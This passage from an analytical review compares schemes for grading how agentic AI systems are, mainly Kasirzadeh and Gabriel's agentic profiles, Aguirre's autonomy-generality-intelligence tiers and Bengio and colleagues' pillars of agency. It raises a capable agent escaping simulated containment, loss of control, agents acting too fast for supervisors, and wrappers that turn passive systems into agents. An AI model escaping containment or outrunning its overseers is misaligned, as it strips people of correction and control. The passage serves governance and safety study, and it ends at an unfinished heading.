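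## Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025 and 2026: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality

Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind wrote largely with regulators in mind. They grade systems on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. Unlike Chan and colleagues and OpenAI, they give each dimension numbered levels, from 0 to 5. The prefixes A, E, GC and G identify the dimensions, so A.3 is level 3 for autonomy.

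Kasirzadeh and Gabriel released the scheme as a preprint in April 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version, "Agentic profiles for effective AI governance", on August 12, 2026. The revision kept the four dimensions and the four example systems, according to 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese press report on the article. However, the definition of an agent changed. In the preprint, an agent pursues its goals through complex and consequential action "across multiple domains", with little outside control. AlphaGo, one of the four examples, fails this definition because it only plays Go. The *Nature* version allows the action to take place in one or more domains, so AlphaGo qualifies. This is an improvement, because a scheme that scores how broadly a system can act shouldn't exclude systems that act in only one domain.

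The abstract is also worded more confidently in the published version, which offers policymakers and others guidance rather than an opportunity to develop approaches to governance, as the preprint did. Most of the other reported changes are new examples and safeguards.

### From seven definitions to four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel started from seven definitions of an agent in computer science, published between 1995 and 2024. One is Russell and Norvig's, which is broad enough to include a clock. Another, from 1997, requires an agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda". A third, from 2023, describes simulated characters who wake up, cook breakfast and head to work, and a fourth comes from Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found that the definitions all describe systems that act without step-by-step control, affect an environment and work towards a goal.

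Some of the matches are strained. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that all seven definitions involve autonomy and goals, and cite Russell and Norvig for both. But Russell and Norvig's definition requires only perceiving and acting, so it includes no goal and leaves open who controls the action. None of the seven mentions the complexity of goals. Several mention planning or working over a long period, and they argue that complexity is the crucial property behind these.

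Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede that generality is not an explicit feature of every definition, and the evidence is thin where they do find it. For example, they read it into OpenAI's phrase about behaviour that nobody "specified in advance", which is much closer to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification. A system can behave in ways nobody specified without being general, as AlphaGo did when it found new Go moves but couldn't play draughts. Three of the seven definitions refer to acting over time or repeatedly, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not make persistence a dimension.

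The definitions suggested the dimensions but did not determine them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a better reason for including generality, which is that nobody can forecast an agent's impact without knowing how broad it is. This reason concerns governance and does not depend on whether textbooks mention breadth.

Three of the four scales are simple ladders.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
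|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Depends entirely on the principal | Has no goal | Can't perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task, while the principal directly oversees the others | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, with no transfer to related ones |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a set of related tasks, such as board games |
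| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | Works across most domains of human cognitive work |
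| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Does all of this, generates its own goals without limit and interprets underspecified ones | Does every human cognitive task |

### Autonomy counts tasks as well as oversight

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to perform actions without external direction or control. That control usually comes from a human principal but can also come from another AI system. They adapt their autonomy levels from SAE International's levels for cars. Driving is one job with known parts, such as steering and braking, so an engineer can list what the car does and what the driver does. But there is no such list for agents in general, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't explain how to count the "tasks" their levels refer to.

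An assessor could reasonably give either A.1 or A.5 to an irrigation controller that waters a field for months while nobody watches. The controller does a single task, which suggests A.1. But since it does that task without oversight, it does all its tasks without oversight, which is A.5.

Counting tasks also makes the autonomy level depend on breadth. The step from A.1 to A.2 is partly a step from one task to a range of tasks, so a system that learns a second task may rise on autonomy and generality at once. Added breadth can also lower the autonomy level. Suppose a household robot vacuums and does the laundry unsupervised, and can do nothing else. If the manufacturer adds five functions that each need the owner's approval, the robot no longer does most of its tasks alone, so its autonomy level falls even though it still vacuums unsupervised.

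AlphaGo's autonomy level depends on how its task is defined. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place it at A.3, even though it picks every move by itself, because people start and end the games, deal with technical problems and make sure that tournament rules are followed. They therefore seem to treat the task as running a match. An assessor who treated it as playing Go would probably choose A.4.

Another difficulty is that the levels describe what a system *can* do. Lassiter and Bent class this scale as based on the agent's task performance rather than the user's role, and they repeat the objection from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can set autonomy separately from capability. For example, a bank might install an agent that could process most loan applications alone, but have a clerk approve each one. The agent's ability would put it at A.3, but the clerk's approval means it operates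 at a lower level. A regulator who wants to know how much supervision exists needs the lower level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably accept that level, since they want profiles to reflect deployment, but the wording of the levels doesn't require agents to be scored that way.

An example in the *Nature* version supports grading oversight separately. As 凤凰网 describes it, a highly autonomous agent controlling a power grid misreads a change in voltage and reroutes power wrongly several times before its supervisor has understood the first alarm. The danger comes from the agent acting too quickly for anyone to check, regardless of how many tasks it has. Having a human nominally in charge is therefore not enough. Someone has to verify that this person has the time, information and authority to take over.

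### The efficacy matrix

*Efficacy* is an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial program that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars on its own. In their account, efficacy depends on the kind of environment the agent is in and how much control it has there.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish four degrees of control. An agent with *observation only* can't change anything. *Constrained* control produces small effects that are typically local and temporary. *Intermediate* control produces substantial and lasting change, and *comprehensive* control gives the agent nearly full control of its environment.

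The environment can be of three kinds. A *simulated* environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a *mediated* environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output or act on it. In a *physical* environment, it acts on tangible objects with no human in between. Combining control and environment gives the level:

| Degree of control | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
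|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Apart from the row for observation only, the matrix is a simple sum. Number the degrees of control from 1 to 3 and the environments from 0 to 2, and then:

efficacy level = control + environment

The matrix adds two scales that show only order, which is as arbitrary as adding Waymo's autonomy to its generality. It treats the step from constrained to intermediate control as equal to the step from a mediated to a physical environment, and nothing establishes that. Someone could just as well number the environments from 1 to 3 and multiply by the level of control, with constrained as 1 and intermediate as 2. An agent with constrained control of a physical environment would then score 3 and one with intermediate control of a mediated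 environment would score 4, whereas the matrix puts both at E.3.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these judgements heuristics. They accept that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale or reversibility could be added. They also say that a precise view of efficacy requires looking at the sector in which a system works. The columns are supposed to reflect how consequential an environment is for human life and well-being, but a thermostat in a garden shed and one in an incubator for premature babies are both at E.3, because both are constrained agents in a physical environment.

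The number of people affected has no clear place in the matrix either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that building an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users dramatically increases its efficacy. If the agent only talks to people, its environment stays mediated, so the increase would have to appear as a higher degree of control. But the definitions of control don't mention users.

### AlphaGo's control of the board

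Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at E.1, the level for constrained control of a simulated environment, because it can affect the outcome of a game but can't change the rules of Go. Yet they also credit it with "complete mastery" of that environment, and comprehensive control would make it E.3.

By that standard, hardly any game-playing program could score above E.1. It would also lower the score of the Waymo car, which can't change the traffic laws. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Waymo at E.4, intermediate control of a physical environment, citing the lasting changes it makes to traffic flow and the real consequences of its actions for other people. A crash has lasting consequences, but an ordinary taxi ride affects traffic only locally and briefly. That fits their description of constrained control, which would put the car at E.3. One careful assessor could therefore place AlphaGo and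 a driverless car on the same level, while another could place them three levels apart.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a measure called *empowerment* could make the degrees of control more exact. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. It captures how far an agent's actions can influence what its sensors later register, as the most information that the choice of action can carry about the later readings. If every action has a predictable result, then:

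empowerment = log₂(number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart)

A lamp switch with two positions has an empowerment of 1 bit, and a dimmer with eight settings has 3 bits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a version of empowerment that runs from 0 to 1, with constrained control below 0.33, intermediate control from 0.33 to 0.67, and comprehensive control above 0.67.

Converting bits to such a scale requires dividing by a maximum, and the result depends heavily on the choice of maximum. If the maximum is the most information that the agent's own set of actions could carry, the lamp switch scores 1 and counts as comprehensive. AlphaGo also scores 1, because each legal move leads to a different board, and it would be at E.3. If the maximum is what an imaginary agent with control of the whole world could achieve, every existing system scores close to 0. Empowerment also doesn't measure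 how valuable the results are to anyone, so it could replace only the rows of the matrix.

### Software that acts on live websites

More seriously, the matrix has no column for agents that act directly on real digital systems, for example by deleting files from a company's server, posting from someone's account or moving money between banks. These agents are not in a simulation. Their environment isn't mediated, because no person has to interpret or carry out their actions, and it isn't physical as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it, because the agents handle no tangible objects. The matrix therefore has no column for the trading program that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use to explain why efficacy matters.

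Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at E.3, reasoning that it acts "primarily via a mediated environment" but can shape the world more directly through a computer. That fits intermediate control of a mediated environment, though "mediated" is an odd description of an agent that fills in and submits a web form itself. An assessor who thinks the absence of a human is what matters could use the physical column instead, where constrained control also gives E.3 but intermediate control gives E.4. The published level may well be reasonable, but reaching it from the matrix requires a decision that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave to the assessor.

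The columns conflate two distinctions. One is whether a human stands between the agent and the result, which Chan and colleagues call directness of impact. The other is whether the agent handles physical things. A chatbot that guides a surgeon has physical results but acts through a human, while a program that empties a bank account acts directly but digitally.

Other recent work treats digital environments as a separate category. In *Physical AI* (2026), digital agents act on information and affect the physical world only through an external system. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes digital, social, virtual and physical environments.

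A digital column could go between the mediated and physical ones, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) offers some support for that order. Digital environments are easy to copy and reset, whereas physical ones bring constraints of time and irreversibility. But a test copy of a website is easier to reset than the live site. A customer can't take back an email that has gone out or medical records that an agent has published. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that environments differ in how far their states persist, whether actions are reversible and what the consequences are for others. By those criteria, a live payment system belongs closer to the physical column than to the mediated one, and asking whether actions are reversible would work better than asking whether the agent acts on physical objects.

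Most people who have used the scheme have left out the matrix. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) uses all four dimensions to define the agents it discusses, but treats efficacy as the ability to interact directly with an environment, particularly through external tools. Staufer and colleagues replaced efficacy with "environmental interaction" for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. In practice, they required an agent to be able to choose its tools and to have write access to a computer, meaning it could change things there. Both versions are easy to apply to an agent on a live website, but they are much closer to directness of impact than to efficacy, since neither takes into account how consequential the environment is.

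The gap seems to remain in the *Nature* version, since 凤凰网's report still lists only simulated, mediated and physical environments. According to the report, an agent with medium control of a physical environment, such as a driverless car, may also be at the same level as one with high control of a simulated environment. In the preprint the first is at E.4 and the second at E.3, so either the levels in the matrix have changed or the report is inexact.

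### Goal complexity and subgoals

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce goal complexity by observing that turning off a light is easier than choosing the right interest rate for a national economy. They compare a complex goal to a big maze with a long route and many choices at each junction. Trade-offs also make a goal more complex, as when a search drone has to cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. Conditions add complexity too, because achieving something while preventing something else is harder than just achieving it.

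The levels, however, depend mostly on subgoals. They draw on *hierarchical planning*, a branch of AI in which a planner breaks an abstract task into smaller ones until it reaches actions it can carry out. For example, a planner might break organising a conference into finding a venue and inviting speakers, then break finding a venue into phoning hotels.

AlphaGo's goal complexity depends on whether it is judged by the size of the maze or by subgoals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that Go has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe, which makes for an enormous maze. But they place AlphaGo at GC.2 because it pursues the single goal of maximising its chance of winning. They place ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3 because it responds sensibly to a range of complicated requests, but add that it lacks the reasoning to break a request into subtasks when the goal is complex enough. This fits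 poorly with GC.3, which is defined by breaking a complex goal into subgoals. Handling a range of requests is also evidence of generality, so ChatGPT-3.5 seems to rank above AlphaGo partly because it is broader.

GC.5 combines two abilities that needn't go together: generating goals without limit and interpreting underspecified objectives. Ordinary chatbots can already give a usable answer to an underspecified request, such as "something nice for my aunt's birthday card", but they don't set their own goals.

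This affects research that relies on the scheme. Carro and Lagnado adopted the preprint's definition of an agent for their experiments on blame, and say their stories varied autonomy while leaving efficacy, goal complexity and generality unchanged. But in one story the AI interpreted an underspecified request and in another it chose its own goal, and the scheme treats both abilities as marks of GC.5. The stories therefore arguably varied goal complexity too, so the shift in blame may not be due to autonomy alone.

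Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose *plan length* as a practical measure. An assessor would count the steps a task takes and compare that with the number people need for similar tasks. This is easier than counting subgoals, but it gives high scores to long, repetitive tasks that need almost no planning, such as entering ten thousand receipts into a spreadsheet. Staufer and colleagues used a modest version, which required an agent to take a high-level request without step-by-step instructions and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. An assistant that looks up the weather in three cities before suggesting a weekend destination could pass. That threshold is low for a criterion meant to capture long-term planning, though it excludes systems that can only chat.

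### Complexity classes apply to families of problems

In footnotes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link the levels of goal complexity to complexity classes, which computer scientists use to group problems by difficulty. P contains problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. They associate GC.1 with P, GC.3 and GC.4 with NP, and GC.5 with problems beyond the usual classes, such as undecidable problems, for which no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

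The link is doubtful because the classes don't apply to single goals. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a decision problem corresponds to a set of cases, such as all prime numbers, and the task is to decide whether a given case belongs to that set. The classes describe how the work grows as the cases get larger. "Solve this morning's sudoku" is one case, and a program with the answer stored can print it at once. Sudoku has a complexity class only when the problem covers grids of every size.

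An agent's goals are usually single cases. Most belong to several families of cases, and there is no rule for choosing which family to use. A nine-by-nine sudoku, for example, belongs both to the family of all sudokus, of any size, and to the family of nine-by-nine sudokus, which is finite and therefore trivial in this theory.

The classes also fail to separate the levels. Every problem in P is also in NP, so placing a goal in NP doesn't show that it is harder than a GC.1 goal, and GC.3 and GC.4 have the same class. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave GC.2 no class, but Lassiter and Bent, who repeat the mapping, assign it to P. AlphaGo is at GC.2, yet Go generalized to boards of any size, under the Japanese rules for repeated captures, is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and mathematicians have proved that such problems lie outside P.

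Research on hierarchical planning supports the same conclusion. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) describes how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists, and *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) repeats the results. If the planner may break tasks down freely and the order of the steps is partly open, the question is undecidable. It becomes decidable when the steps have a fixed order, but it can still be far harder than anything in NP. It is in NP when all the tasks are primitive, meaning that the planner can't break them down further. So breaking goals into subgoals, which defines GC.3, takes the general problem out of NP and makes it undecidable, a property that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve for GC.5.

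They hedge the mapping with words like "typically" and "often", and none of the levels depends on it, so a reader can use the scale without the footnotes.

The footnotes also give other measures, which can contradict each other. One is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest possible description of something. By this measure, copying out a particular telephone directory is a more complex goal than winning at Go, because its description must include all the numbers, while the rules of Go fit on a page or two.

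### Generality and the meaning of mastery

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define generality as the ability to work effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks. They treat it as a matter of degree, whereas earlier work by Google DeepMind researchers sorted systems into narrow and general. According to 凤凰网, the *Nature* version uses two examples to show how generality differs from goal complexity. A system that manages the world's air traffic has very complex goals in a single field, while a simple household assistant may do easy things in many parts of life.

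That pair is convincing, and it improves on OpenAI's scheme, in which breadth raised two components at once. The levels are less clear. Lassiter and Bent point out that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never define "mastery", although G.1 and G.2 depend on it. They suggest borrowing from behavioural research, where practitioners look at how accurate a learner is and how often the learner reaches that accuracy.

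The missing definition matters because the standard seems to change partway up the scale. At G.1 and G.2 an agent has to master its tasks, but at G.3 it only has to "operate successfully". AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players, is at G.1. ChatGPT-3.5 is at G.3 for completing tasks such as translation and giving advice, though nobody would say it had mastered them to the same degree. A program that plays one game badly fits no level, because it can perform a task, which rules out G.0, but hasn't mastered it, which rules out G.1.

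Counting tasks is a problem here, as it was for autonomy. Waymo is at G.2 because it handles the "bundle of tasks" involved in driving and navigation. Someone who regarded driving as one task would put Waymo at G.1 with AlphaGo, and someone who divided Go into openings, captures and endgames could move AlphaGo up to G.2.

### What a regulator is meant to learn from a profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that existing rules tend to follow one of two approaches. Some, such as the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, match safeguards to a system's overall risk. Others vary by sector and treat a car differently from a classroom assistant. They argue that both approaches can benefit from knowing what kind of agent is involved. Each dimension is meant to help with a different decision.

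| Dimension | What it helps a regulator decide | At low levels | At high levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How closely people must supervise the agent | Periodic review | Continuous monitoring and a way to override it |
| Efficacy | How much risk the agent poses | Basic controls on a contained system | Impact assessments and comprehensive safety measures |
| Goal complexity | How to check that the agent does what people want | Comparing its output with the instructions | Specialised methods, including inspection of the model's internal workings |
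| Generality | How widely the rules should apply | Rules for one sector | Rules that span sectors |

Goal complexity is the hardest of these dimensions for a regulator to handle. An inspector can check an agent that summarises documents by comparing its summaries with ones that people wrote. No such comparison exists for an agent that balances many aims over several months, and its results may become visible too late to correct. According to 凤凰网, the *Nature* version proposes identifiers for the individual actions of such agents, so that an auditor can trace what an agent did step by step.

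The dimensions are less independent than the table suggests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that full autonomy is undesirable unless an agent's efficacy is wholly contained, the agent is robustly aligned and its capabilities are significantly limited. A regulator therefore can't decide how much supervision an A.5 system needs from its autonomy level alone. They also note a concern that a highly capable agent might escape from a simulated environment. If that is possible, a low efficacy level depends as much on the quality of the containment as on the agent, and becomes less reassuring as the agent's capabilities increase.

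These dependencies are a good reason to report a profile instead of a total. A driverless car and a general-purpose assistant may look about equally agentic overall, but the car needs rules about physical safety and the assistant needs rules that work in many sectors. According to 凤凰网, the central lesson of the *Nature* article is that a stronger agent may need a different kind of regulation, not necessarily more of it. Its report also lists open problems, including who should draw up the profiles, who should set the criteria for each level, and how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and platform owners.

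### Why tools and memory change a profile

Additions to a system can change its profile while the underlying model stays the same, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain which dimensions each one affects. Connecting a model to outside services raises its efficacy. Access to up-to-date information lets it pursue more complex goals, because it no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. Better reasoning raises autonomy as well as goal complexity, since the agent can get past obstacles without asking for help.

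Memory affects the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue. An agent that forgets everything at the end of a session can help plan a house move, but it can't remember next week that the removal firm never replied. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say weak memory severely limits the long-term goals that many language models can pursue.

The scores fit this account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and level with it on generality. Access to tools may well substantially change how an agent should be governed, as has been suggested from these scores, but the comparison doesn't show it. The two systems run on different models, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute Claude's higher goal complexity to stronger reasoning. A fairer test would profile the same model with and without tools.

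Changes like these raise the question of when one agent becomes a different one, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare to a similar difficulty in licensing software. They favour regular reassessment of each deployment, though this would be a lot of work for a regulator. A company can give an assistant access to its payment system in an afternoon, and the efficacy score in a profile drawn up that morning would already be wrong. Reassessment after any change in tools, memory or permissions would catch this, whereas an annual review could miss it for most of a year.

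## Aguirre, 2025: autonomy, generality and intelligence

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their scheme to describe every kind of agent. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, has a narrower aim. He wants governments to stop companies from building AI that outperforms people in nearly every field and acts on its own, at least until somebody shows it is safe. He therefore needs a way to distinguish such systems from the many others he wants companies to keep building.

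The dangerous kind of AI is usually called AGI, which people often explain as human-level AI. Aguirre thinks this is too vague, because people differ widely in ability at any given task, and one AI can be far better than people at arithmetic but worse at creative problem-solving. He suggests reading the letters as "autonomous general intelligence", so that each letter stands for one property.

*Autonomy* is independence of action. It ranges from passive systems, which provide information for the user to act on, to agents that act with little input or oversight. *Generality* is the breadth of a system's scope and tasks, and *intelligence* is competence at cognitive tasks. A program that translates contracts very well on request is intelligent in this sense, but neither general nor autonomous.

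### The abilities behind each property

Aguirre lists abilities in which the general-purpose AI of mid-2024 fell short of human experts. He assigns most of these abilities to autonomy, generality or intelligence, and says companies would need to improve them before users could delegate real actions to an assistant.

| Property | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Planning, agency, originality, self-direction, self-reference, self-awareness |
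| Generality | Multi-sense processing, embodied intelligence, flexible problem-solving |
| Intelligence | Truth-grounding, learning and memory, abstraction and recursion, world-modelling |

"Agency" here means taking actions to pursue goals, and "self-direction" means developing goals of one's own. Truth-grounding is the ability to avoid making things up. Two abilities from the original list, reasoning and sentience, have no corresponding property. Aguirre considered reasoning essentially solved by March 2025, and he thinks it's not clear that a dangerous system needs sentience.

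Some of the assignments make sense. Planning fits under autonomy because a system that plans better relies less on a person to supply the next step. But planning could equally well go under intelligence, and elsewhere Aguirre puts it there. His table of abilities groups planning with reasoning as a core cognitive capability, and a later chapter describes intelligence as the ability to plan and carry out activities that bring the future closer to a set of goals. A system could draw up an excellent ten-year plan for a railway and still have no independence if managers carried out every step.

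The abilities Aguirre lists under generality don't match his own examples. A self-driving car combines several sensors and moves through the physical world, so it has multi-sense processing and embodied intelligence, yet he classes it as narrow. He classes GPT-4 as strongly general, though it has no body. His placement of memory under intelligence is also doubtful, because an agent that forgets what it did last week needs somebody to remind it, which makes it less autonomous.

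Aguirre notes that the abilities are not independent and that improving one usually improves others, so we shouldn't expect them to divide cleanly. The list is a good enough forecast of what companies would work on, but it doesn't help an assessor much, because a system's score on planning or memory could count towards more than one property.

### Three overlapping circles

Aguirre draws autonomy, generality and intelligence as overlapping circles rather than grading how agentic a system is overall. He locates the danger in the middle, where all three are high. His examples of the least problematic systems include a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous only), a small language model (general only) and AlphaGo (capable, but narrow and easy to control). Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier. Tools can be dangerous too, but he compares a dangerous tool to a chainsaw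 and an uncontrollable system to a pet tiger.

The best argument for focusing on the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence is Aguirre's claim that it would let companies replace people outright. If any one property is missing, a person still has to act on a passive system's answers, check a weak system's work, or do the parts of the job that a narrow system can't.

This also makes the triad a poor measure of agenticness. Only autonomy is close to what Chan and colleagues call agency. A chatbot that gets better at chemistry moves towards the middle of Aguirre's diagram without becoming more agentic.

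Keeping a system from being high in all three properties may be difficult. Aguirre concedes in a note that pushing one property very hard tends to raise the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. The possible remedies he mentions are deliberately limiting a system's ability to plan and building an "oracle" that avoids answering questions about what to do.

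### Strict liability and safe harbours

Aguirre wants the law to treat building or running a system that is high on all three properties as abnormally dangerous, much as it treats transporting explosives. Developers would face *strict liability*, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so an injured person could claim from any of the companies responsible and leave them to divide the cost. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and judges could order dangerous work to stop.

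Under ordinary US liability rules, an injured person has to show that somebody was at fault. Aguirre thinks this works badly for AI because nobody fully understands how the systems operate and many companies may contribute to one product. Suppose an agent empties a customer's bank account. The model's developer could blame the company that connected it to the bank, that company could blame the model, and the customer might not be able to prove who was at fault.

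A developer could return to the ordinary rules through a *safe harbour*. Lacking any one of the three properties would be enough, and Aguirre gives an example for each:

- A capable and trustworthy but limited personal assistant is general and autonomous, but weak.
- A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and existing regulation of cars would still apply.
- A highly capable general system may be passive, with little ability to act independently.

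There are also safe harbours for systems that use relatively little computation and for systems guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable. A developer would need only credible estimates to claim the safe harbour for computation. All the others would require a *safety case*, a documented argument that an agency or an accredited auditor has to approve.

Aguirre hopes that companies will respond by not building full AGI until they can make it trustworthy. They would have a strong incentive to wait, because liability would jump once a system combined autonomy, generality and intelligence. A company with an expert-level general system would have good reason to keep it passive, but also to argue that a fairly independent system was still passive.

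Aguirre partly anticipates this. To count as passive, a system must have very little ability to act without direct human involvement "even under modest modification". But he notes that developers can turn language models into agents with wrappers, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and carry out its suggestions. Read strictly, the condition would therefore exclude most capable language models, probably including his own example of a passive system. The condition is reasonable, since wrappers are easy to write, but it means that classifying language models depends almost entirely on their generality and intelligence.

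### Five risk tiers

Aguirre regards liability as a quick first step, because regulation takes years. Appendix D of the essay proposes the regulation that would follow. It sorts systems into risk tiers by the three properties and adds a fifth tier based on computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

| Tier | Trigger | Requirements for training | Requirements for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
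| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Possibly safety cases that national authorities approve, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below authorised levels, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a bounded risk of major harm, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
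| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Aguirre reduces each dimension to strong or weak, and up to RT-3, a system's tier is the number of dimensions in which it is strong. GPT-4 (strong only in generality) and a simple trading bot (strong only in autonomy) are therefore both at RT-1, though the bot could lose a lot of money before anybody noticed a fault.

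The requirements at RT-1 vary with risk and use, which partly addresses this. Aguirre also suggests that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. That exception is sensible, but it means a single property can be enough to make a system seriously dangerous in some fields.

RT-4 depends on computation rather than on the three properties. Aguirre admits that computation is a very imperfect proxy for capability, but regulators can measure it, which makes the caps a useful backstop. The caps would need regular revision, though. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the efficiency of the most capable systems improved as quickly, developers could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP system in three years with about a sixteenth of the computation, well under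 the cap.

### How high is "high"?

In the essay's fourth chapter, *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre describes types of AI as points on continuous spectra. But his proposals need a threshold for each property, and the main text doesn't say where "high" begins. Appendix D does define "strong", in words and examples.

| Property | What counts as strong | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
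| Autonomy | Performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or could easily be made to | Self-driving cars, robots, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Has a wide scope, does tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, at a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

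Assessors could easily disagree about what makes oversight "significant" or scope "wide". Aguirre leaves more precise definitions to company consortia working with nonprofits and government agencies.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari games, illustrates the difficulty. It is strong in generality and intelligence, which puts it at RT-2. Its developer would therefore have to register it before training and submit it to independent audits before release, which is a lot of supervision for a program that plays games. Its generality is also debatable, because DeepMind trained it on each game separately, while the definition requires ability at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. A stricter assessor would call it narrow and put it at RT-1.

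The self-driving car is a borderline case too. Aguirre describes it only as narrow and autonomous, which suggests RT-1, but if it drives as well as an expert human, it is also strong in intelligence and belongs in RT-2.

Where the lines are drawn also determines whether Aguirre was right to say, in March 2025, that the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence was "currently unique to humans". TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI* summarises an interview in which he makes the same claim and contrasts autonomous systems with tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something". He defines full AGI as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top-expert level. By that standard the combination can't be unique to humans, because, as he says, no human has that type of intelligence.

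Some AI was already close by the lower standard of Appendix D. Aguirre counts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as strong in intelligence, and in a note he describes the company's Deep Research as an assistant that autonomously performs general research. His claim therefore needs a standard between the lower and higher ones that an ordinary skilled person meets but o3 with tools does not.

The claim is now out of date by Appendix D's standard. In late 2026, general-purpose agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they match experts in many other fields. The most capable of them probably belong at RT-3. It is less clear whether any of them is a full AGI in Aguirre's sense, which would include being able to run a company. He accepts that there is a case that autonomous systems at the level of human experts could be manageable, but he worries mainly that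 competition and self-improvement would soon take them past that level.

### Bengio and colleagues' three pillars of agency

Shortly before Aguirre's essay appeared, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) made a similar argument using a different set of dimensions. It names three "pillars of agency", each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. It builds on earlier frameworks by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark.

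*Affordances* are the actions available to a system and the freedom it has to change the world. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to estimate probabilities has no preference, but it gains one if its developers give one class twice the weight of another. *Intelligence* covers knowledge, learning, memory and reasoning, which includes planning.

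Bengio and colleagues hold that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would mitigate most of the risk of losing control. They propose *Scientist AI*, a highly intelligent system that would only estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Removing one pillar should be enough in theory, but as a precaution they restrict two, giving the system no goals and very limited affordances. They warn that a user could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. Aguirre's passive systems have the same weakness.

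Both lists include intelligence, but they define it differently. Bengio and colleagues treat narrowness as a limit on intelligence, so they cannot separately record that AlphaGo excels at one game while a small language model is mediocre at many tasks. Aguirre captures this difference with generality. But his autonomy dimension combines two things that Bengio and colleagues separate, freedom to act and possession of a goal.

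### What is lost without goals

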